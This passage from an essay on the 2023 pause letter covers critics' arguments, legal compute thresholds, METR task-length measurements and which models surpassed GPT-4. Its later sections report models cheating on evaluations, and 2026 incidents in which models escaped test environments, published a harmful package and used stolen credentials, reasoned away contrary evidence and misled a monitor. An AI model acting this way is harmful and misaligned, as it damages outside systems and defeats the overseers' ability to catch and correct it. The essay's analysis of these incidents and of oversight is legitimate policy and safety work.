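They agreed with FLI's proposal to watermark synthetic media and had made the same proposal in 2021, according to their statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they complained that fear of imaginary "powerful digital minds" overshadowed the proposal. Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

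Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most detailed version of this case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They took three of FLI's fears and described a version of each that was already happening:

- FLI feared a flood of propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that spreading disinformation was the hard part, since programs able to write it had been around for some time. They worried more about people trusting careless output. CNET, a technology news site, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41.
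- FLI feared that AI would take all the jobs. They saw companies using artists' work without payment, and paying workers less than $2 an hour to filter toxic material for ChatGPT.
- FLI feared loss of control. They pointed out that users had already got chatbots to leak confidential details, and that an assistant with access to someone's accounts could do worse if an attacker hijacked it.

A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would not have fixed any of these problems. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to apply product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for different uses, such as search engines and medical software. They also thought focusing on the models' power helped the companies by making their products seem otherworldly and giving them an excuse to keep the details secret.

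They added two technical arguments against limiting training. The first was that new abilities now came mainly from connecting models to other software, not from making them larger. This was partly right, since OpenAI had already begun connecting GPT-4 to plugins, but OpenAI attributed the model's exam results mainly to pre-training. The second was that nobody could contain language models, because a compressed one in GPT-3's class could now run on a 2020 laptop. That was a good argument against trying to contain models like GPT-3, but a much weaker one against stopping a training run that needed tens of thousands of chips.

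FLI replied to such critics that AI systems "of any capacity" cause harm and that the two kinds of concern were "not mutually exclusive". It had backed the EU's AI Act and its proposed liability rules. The two sides could have supported most of the same laws, but they disagreed about where politicians should direct their limited attention. The better reply is that product law applies only once a product is sold, which is too late if a model could be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

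Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that premise. They have since argued that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity (summarised by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). According to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, they would rather defend against specific threats, for example by regulating the labs that synthesise viruses or keeping power plants off the internet, than limit what models can do. Such defences work against any model, including one trained in secret or under a compute cap, but only for threats that somebody has anticipated.

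### Research instead of size

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shared FLI's fear of losing control but thought the GPT-4 line might make matters worse. He expected language models to keep improving at some things but always lack other important abilities. He thought AI that transforms the world would need a substantially different design, probably one closer to how the brain learns. He estimated that a human brain does fewer operations per second than a single good AI chip. So GPT-4's scale, or far less, should be enough for someone who finds the right algorithm, and a cap on scale wouldn't stop them.

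Byrnes also thought a cap could speed up the search for better algorithms. If nobody may train anything bigger than GPT-4, reaching the cutting edge becomes cheaper, so more companies and researchers can compete there, and they have to compete on methods. He also listed ways a cap could slow the search. Research assistants based on language models would be worse, AI companies would have less profit to reinvest, and some advances might come only from very large experiments. On balance he expected, without much confidence, that a pause would speed up progress in algorithms. He concluded that a pause would probably be good if dangerous AI turned out to be a scaled-up language model, and probably counterproductive if it needed a very different design.

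For language models, the effect over six months looks fairly small. Better methods usually have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, so six months of progress is equivalent to about 1.6 times as much compute. If the pause had doubled the pace of research, the figure would have been about 2.5 times, compared with the roughly 70-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A pause of several years would have a much larger effect. The calculation also doesn't cover the new kind of algorithm that Byrnes feared, which could arrive in one jump.

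One of Byrnes's readers replied that language models would make all research faster, including the search for new algorithms, so pausing them would slow that research. Byrnes put AI coding assistants in the same category as ordinary programming tools. That comparison now looks wrong, since in METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026, AI itself accounted for most of a doubling in the company's rate of progress. In June 2026 Byrnes said he basically stood by his argument but regretted saying that language models would "plateau". He compared them to chess programs, which get better every year but will never take over the world.

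Byrnes asked researchers to keep dangerous ideas to themselves and companies to stop rewarding publication, though he expected this to gain only a little time. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further, proposing a treaty that would restrict certain AI research as well as the scale of training. But inspectors can find a building full of chips far more easily than they can detect banned research.

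### Numbers in law

Governments soon set the compute thresholds that FLI had left out. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it when he took office in 2025, and Congress has not passed a replacement. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. A milder successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 with a threshold of 10^26. It remains in place, although Trump later issued an order meant to undermine state AI laws.

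Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI co-founder who backed the letter, proposed a much higher threshold two years after it in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where | Compared with GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's example treaty | About a twentieth | Ban |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | About half | Developer evaluates the model, reduces risks and reports serious incidents |
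| 10^26 | US executive order (revoked) | Nearly 5 times | Developer reports to the government |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Nearly 5 times | Developer publishes safety information; the largest firms also publish a safety plan |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's proposal | About 48 times | Ban until an international agreement lifts it |

A fixed number solves the problem of OpenAI's secrecy, because Google can tell whether its next training run will exceed 10^26 FLOP without knowing anything about GPT-4. Lawmakers still have to decide which compute to count. The EU includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California also includes fine-tuning. Most published estimates, including the one for GPT-4, cover only the final pre-training run.

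The letter asked for a halt to training, but the three government measures only require a developer that crosses a legal threshold to assess its model or disclose information about it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds this way. Developers can estimate compute before training, regulators can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares small companies and universities. But compute doesn't track every risk, so the article treats a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny.

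A rough measure is easier to defend in these laws than in the letter, because the laws would give the developer of a harmless model some extra paperwork, while a halt would keep everyone from having the model. Someone who preferred a halt could answer that a developer can file every report on time and still train a model that nobody can control.

Fixed compute thresholds also go out of date in both directions. As methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what once took far more compute, and as chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed it. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could show that larger models were safe.

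His scheme also closes some gaps in FLI's. If a small model were trained on a larger model's output, the larger model's training compute would count toward the small model's total. A second cap, of 10^20 operations per second, would limit how fast anyone could run a model, a danger the letter did not address. Chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote system to keep working, which would automate much of the checking.

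Below the caps, Aguirre sorts systems by whether they are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in the second-lowest of five tiers, with no safety requirements for training. This is consistent with the letter, which objected only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. But a ban that starts at 48 times GPT-4's compute would have allowed every training run that FLI asked labs to stop in 2023. The simplest explanation for the higher threshold is that labs had already trained many of those models by 2025.

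### AI that does AI research

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They feared AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. They did not ask for a pause (Fortune, 2026).

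About a week later, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, proposed some tentative rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. A less drastic rule would have them use 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, so the public would get each model before it could help build the next one.

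These rules would have done little in March 2023, when language models contributed little to AI research. They allow a company to train a model of any size if it has enough compute left, because the group thinks the danger comes from what the company does with the model afterwards.

The group's preferred long-run rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might cap it at 1% a month. With three companies and a dangerous period of 18 months, that would mean roughly a 40% chance of disaster. The group calls the limit enormously high, but thinks the US might not be able to do much better alone while staying ahead of China. James Koppel, the signatory who thought a 1% chance of extinction was too much, would presumably want to stop long before then. The AI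 Futures Project also warns that a malicious government could punish a company it disliked by abusing subjective risk estimates, which would be harder with a fixed share of compute.

| Line | Quantity measured | Who can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful than GPT-4 | Ability or compute relative to GPT-4 | OpenAI, or an auditor with its figures | New tools for existing models; release of finished models |
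| Low ceiling that falls over time | Training compute, adjusted for better methods | Governments that track chips | Models that already exist; sudden advances in method |
| A failed test | Dangerous abilities | The developer, or outside testers with access | Abilities that nobody tests for or manages to draw out |
| Products in use | Harm to users and other people | Regulators and courts | Danger inside a lab before release |
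| Research on new methods | Ideas and experiments | Almost nobody | Larger runs that use known methods |
| Fixed number in law | Training compute | Regulators, from developers' records | Efficient models below the number |
| High cap on training and running | Training compute and operations per second | An international agency, through the chips | Dangerous models below both caps |
| AI used for AI research | Age of the models used, or share of compute | Auditors inside the company | Misuse by customers |
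| Assessed risk | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Independent assessors inside the company | Risks that the assessors underestimate |

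## What models trained past GPT-4 turned out to do

Google was probably the first developer to cross the GPT-4 line, in December 2023, nearly nine months after the date on FLI's letter. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 2.4 times GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo a month earlier, but it is too close to GPT-4 to tell whether it crossed the line.

It was less clear that Gemini Ultra was more powerful. Google reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. But Google got that score by having the model reason through each question 32 times and looking for agreement among the answers. With the simpler method OpenAI had used, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, slightly below GPT-4.

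In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became the first model to clearly beat GPT-4 on capability. It solved 84.9% of the HumanEval programming problems, while GPT-4 had solved 67.0% at its release. Epoch's rough estimate is that Claude 3 Opus took about a quarter less compute to train than GPT-4, so it would count as more powerful than GPT-4 by capability but not by training compute.

By mid-2025, Epoch's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP included 33 models, and Epoch estimated that 14 of them used more compute than GPT-4. The 14 models came from seven companies, two of them Chinese, and Meta was still training one of the models. The list gives no compute figure for eight others, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, which probably used more than GPT-4 too. The count of 14 depends heavily on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch estimated, only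 six of the 14 exceeded it, and if it took three times as much, only three did.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that two public models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by April 2025. The number must be higher now, and Epoch AI projected that it would exceed 200 by 2030.

### GPT-4 on a scale of human time

The line reflected fears about what systems after GPT-4 could do, especially on their own. The best single measure of this is the 50% time horizon from METR, the former ARC evaluation team. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model succeeds at half the time.

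Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, making a program that simulates trading run much faster, takes about eight hours. METR timed professionals with around five years' experience on most of the tasks, ran each AI model about eight times per task, and fitted this curve to the results:

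P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so a model succeeds half the time when t equals h. The tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time, so a model with a two-hour horizon reaches 80% only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes.

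METR (2026) recalculated the horizons in January with 228 tasks. The table sets some of them beside Epoch's compute estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Training compute compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) | about 1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 to 6 minutes (3–12) | 1.8 times |
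| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | 1.6 times |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes (74–201) | no estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes (58–170) | 7 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117–480) | less than GPT-4.5 |

METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current figures may differ somewhat.

GPT-4 could do tasks that take a person three or four minutes, and for more than a year its successors did little better. Claude 3 Opus managed about four minutes. By March 2025 the best public models could do tasks of about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours, measured on a new and harder set of tasks. That is over 400 times as long as GPT-4 could manage, or roughly nine doublings in 44 months,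 though the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact. The paper estimates that the length of task models can do now doubles about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks the model can do. It doesn't mean the model can work unsupervised for that long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people whose times were used for comparison were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code.

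The figure for GPT-4 is also uncertain. METR's earlier set of tasks put GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes and GPT-4 Turbo at 8.5. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as easy for an AI as tasks that take 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's score is at the bottom of this easier range, so part of the increase up to early 2025 required less improvement than its size implies. The later increase from an hour to a day involved tasks that do get steadily harder for models.

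The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could still move each horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put GPT-4's horizon anywhere from about 1.5 to 8 minutes.

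Newer models have also started to cheat on tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR concluded that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts.

Critics think METR's scale overstates how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He calculated that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.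 Given these results, a 27-hour horizon shouldn't be taken to mean that a model can do a day's work in any job. An AI that falls short of a good employee can still be dangerous, though, particularly at hacking, where a program can check success automatically, as in METR's tests.

In the first year after GPT-4, new models could do tasks of about the same length as GPT-4 could. This was reassuring for anyone who had thought in March 2023 that the next model might act independently in the world. The length of tasks that models could do began to grow quickly only when developers changed how they trained them.

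### Where compute stopped tracking ability

Compute is still a useful proxy for power over large ranges, and Epoch still uses it that way, but it worked badly near the GPT-4 line. GPT-4o used nearly twice GPT-4's compute, yet its time horizon is hardly longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about as much compute as GPT-4o, and its time horizon is 17 times GPT-4's. Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from about half to about five times GPT-4's compute, but scale alone would not explain that gap even at five times.

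The main difference is reasoning training, a kind of post-training in which the developer gives a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and uses reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to write out its reasoning at length before it replies. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example, in September 2024. Epoch AI examined four measures of ability and found that progress had clearly accelerated, which seems to match the arrival of these models. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check.

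Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts by GPT-4 Turbo and o1. GPT-4 Turbo kept repeating an action that wasn't working in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32, though o1 was failing at harder tasks.

GPT-4.5 is the best-known case of a developer using far more compute for modest gains. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company had been aiming for another tenfold jump and had to spread the training over more than one cluster of chips, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the February 2025 release was "widely seen as disappointing" and fed doubts about scaling inside AI companies.

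The disappointment may have come more from people's expectations than from scaling itself. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 text models, released within eight months of one another, to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute. He extended that trend to ten times GPT-4's compute and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above it. Scaling laws had never predicted a dramatic jump from one large run. He thought smaller models followed because researchers had found far cheaper gains elsewhere in training.

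Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large GPT-4.5 was. Epoch lists it at about three times GPT-4's compute rather than ten times, but that estimate seems to be based on test scores, a method that would underestimate the compute of any model that performed worse than expected.

OpenAI then built a better model, GPT-5, with less training compute because it concentrated on scaling post-training, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expected the company to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to use them. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, which a limit on single runs would not cover.

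DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, seems to be the clearest case of training compute being a poor measure of a model's power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives its training compute as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, two points above GPT-4. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. By then, a developer could build a model stronger than GPT-4, and give it reasoning training, with far less compute than GPT-4 used.

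### What a compute line would have caught

By Epoch's figures, if governments had banned training runs larger than GPT-4's in March 2023 and kept the ban in place, it would have stopped Gemini Ultra, GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5, Grok-3, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It would probably have stopped o1 and o3 too, since Epoch thinks OpenAI built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. It would not have stopped Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro or either DeepSeek model.

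That is a fairly good result for the rule, but it assumes that developers would have ignored the rule when planning their runs. GPT-4o and the two Claude Sonnets took less than twice GPT-4's compute. A company facing a hard limit could have trained a slightly smaller version, lost a little quality, and then applied the same reasoning training, which produced most of the gain. OpenAI could even have tried it on GPT-4 itself. The line would have held back developers who wanted bigger models but still allowed the reasoning training that turned out to matter most for long tasks.

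Running a model also uses compute, and this can partly replace training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing legal thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none imposes any duty on the compute used to run a model. In its illustration, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. It also cites earlier work on other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. It proposes keeping thresholds only as a first filter, a much smaller role than FLI wanted for its line.

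The GPT-4 line looks more reasonable over the six months FLI asked for. In that period, nobody publicly showed a reasoning model, and Gemini Ultra, the most important model known to be in training, was larger than GPT-4. Compute became a poor guide to capability from late 2024, about a year after a six-month pause would have ended.

### When models got out of their tests

No loss-of-control event followed the first models past GPT-4. Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o reached millions of users and caused the kinds of harm already known from GPT-4, such as errors and help with fraud. Reports of something closer to what FLI had feared came in the summer of 2026, more than three years after the letter.

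On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

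Anthropic published the most detailed account of causes in September. In all four of its incidents, a model was doing a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the exercises had misconfigured them, so the models could reach the real internet. They treated real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model mistook a real company for the fictional target because the names matched.

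In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew part of that in September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and varied the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not change the model's behaviour much, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames two alignment failures as well as the misconfiguration: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in finishing a task.

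A separate case supports the revised view. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured environment can't explain this case.

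According to Anthropic, each run involved a single copy of a model that kept to the exercise it had been given. The company found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other copies or pursue a goal beyond the task. It thinks incidents like these are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack and extra safeguards are running. A scan of about 481 million transcripts turned up no other case as severe. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and its successors about 30%. All of this is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, though it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

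By the usual definition these were not losses of control, because people could have ended any of the runs and the models didn't resist. The runs continued because nobody was watching them closely enough. Anthropic identified the January incident only in August, during a search of old records. Its pre-release testing had not predicted misbehaviour this severe. One of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case even if it had been running, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

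The incidents also show how much more capable models had become. In METR's 2023 trial, a GPT-4 agent got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting. Mythos 5 needed an email address and could not get a phone number to register one, so it found a free provider that the software library had not blocked and carried on. It was only trying to finish an exercise, but a system trying to escape human control would need the same persistence.

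### Early, or while stopping was cheap

One possible reading of this record is that FLI raised the alarm several model generations early. If so, models a little past GPT-4 should have done no great damage, and danger should have grown in steps people could see. Most of the facts about the first two years fit this reading. Time horizons hardly moved for a year, and Greenblatt still saw no sudden leap in August 2025. Anthropic's earliest known break-in came 34 months after the letter. It did limited harm, and Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots".

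The limits of what a pause could have achieved also support this reading. Researchers in 2026 are studying models that cheat on their training tasks, reason their way into dismissing evidence, and mislead monitors with their written reasoning. Much of this research concerns models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Such models barely existed in 2023, so six months of work on GPT-4 could have produced better audits and institutions but hardly tests for these faults.

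The absence of a catastrophe, however, is weak evidence against the position of someone like James Koppel, the signatory who would not accept even a 1% risk. If each of the 14 models on Epoch's list had carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, there would have been about an 87% chance that none of them caused one. At 5% each, that chance would have been about 49%, and at 20% each, about 4%.

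The other reading is that FLI asked for a halt while halting was still easy. If so, more companies will be able to cross the line each year, crossing it will take less hardware, and even real incidents won't stop anyone. The evidence strongly supports the first two predictions. In March 2023 OpenAI was the only company that had shown the public a model at GPT-4's level. Two years later at least six others had trained models larger than GPT-4, and DeepSeek had beaten GPT-4 on some tests with a fraction of its compute. Epoch expects the leading models' new abilities to be widely available in open models, which anyone can download, in less than a year.

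On the third prediction, the incidents of 2026 did change some behaviour. Anthropic tightened its test environments and says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". But it and its competitors have kept releasing stronger models. A company has little reason to stop alone, and many more companies would have to agree now than in 2023.

The weak point of this reading is that the pause would have lasted only six months. If labs had stopped in March 2023 and resumed in September, they would most likely have built the same sequence of models a few months later, with no more agreement about when to stop next. The pause would have been worth the little it required labs to give up only if people had used it to set up something lasting, such as inspections or a rule that could keep tracking the danger as training methods changed.

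The two readings are compatible, because one is about how dangerous the next model was and the other is about the downsides of stopping. They support different decisions only if warnings come too late to act on. The 2026 incidents are mixed evidence on whether warnings come in time, because the harm was small but the developer learned of it only afterwards, in one case seven months later.

Neither reading can be tested, because no pause took place. Labs adopted safety policies and more outside testing in the years after the letter, which may partly explain why little serious harm was recorded, or may have made no difference. DeepSeek came closest to working under a compute cap, since US export controls kept it from buying the best chips. It surpassed GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute, which gives some support to Steven Byrnes's worry that a cap on scale would push researchers towards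 better methods. But it did so 21 months after GPT-4's release and could learn from other labs' published work and products, so its success is weak evidence of what OpenAI and Google would have done if all the labs had stopped together.
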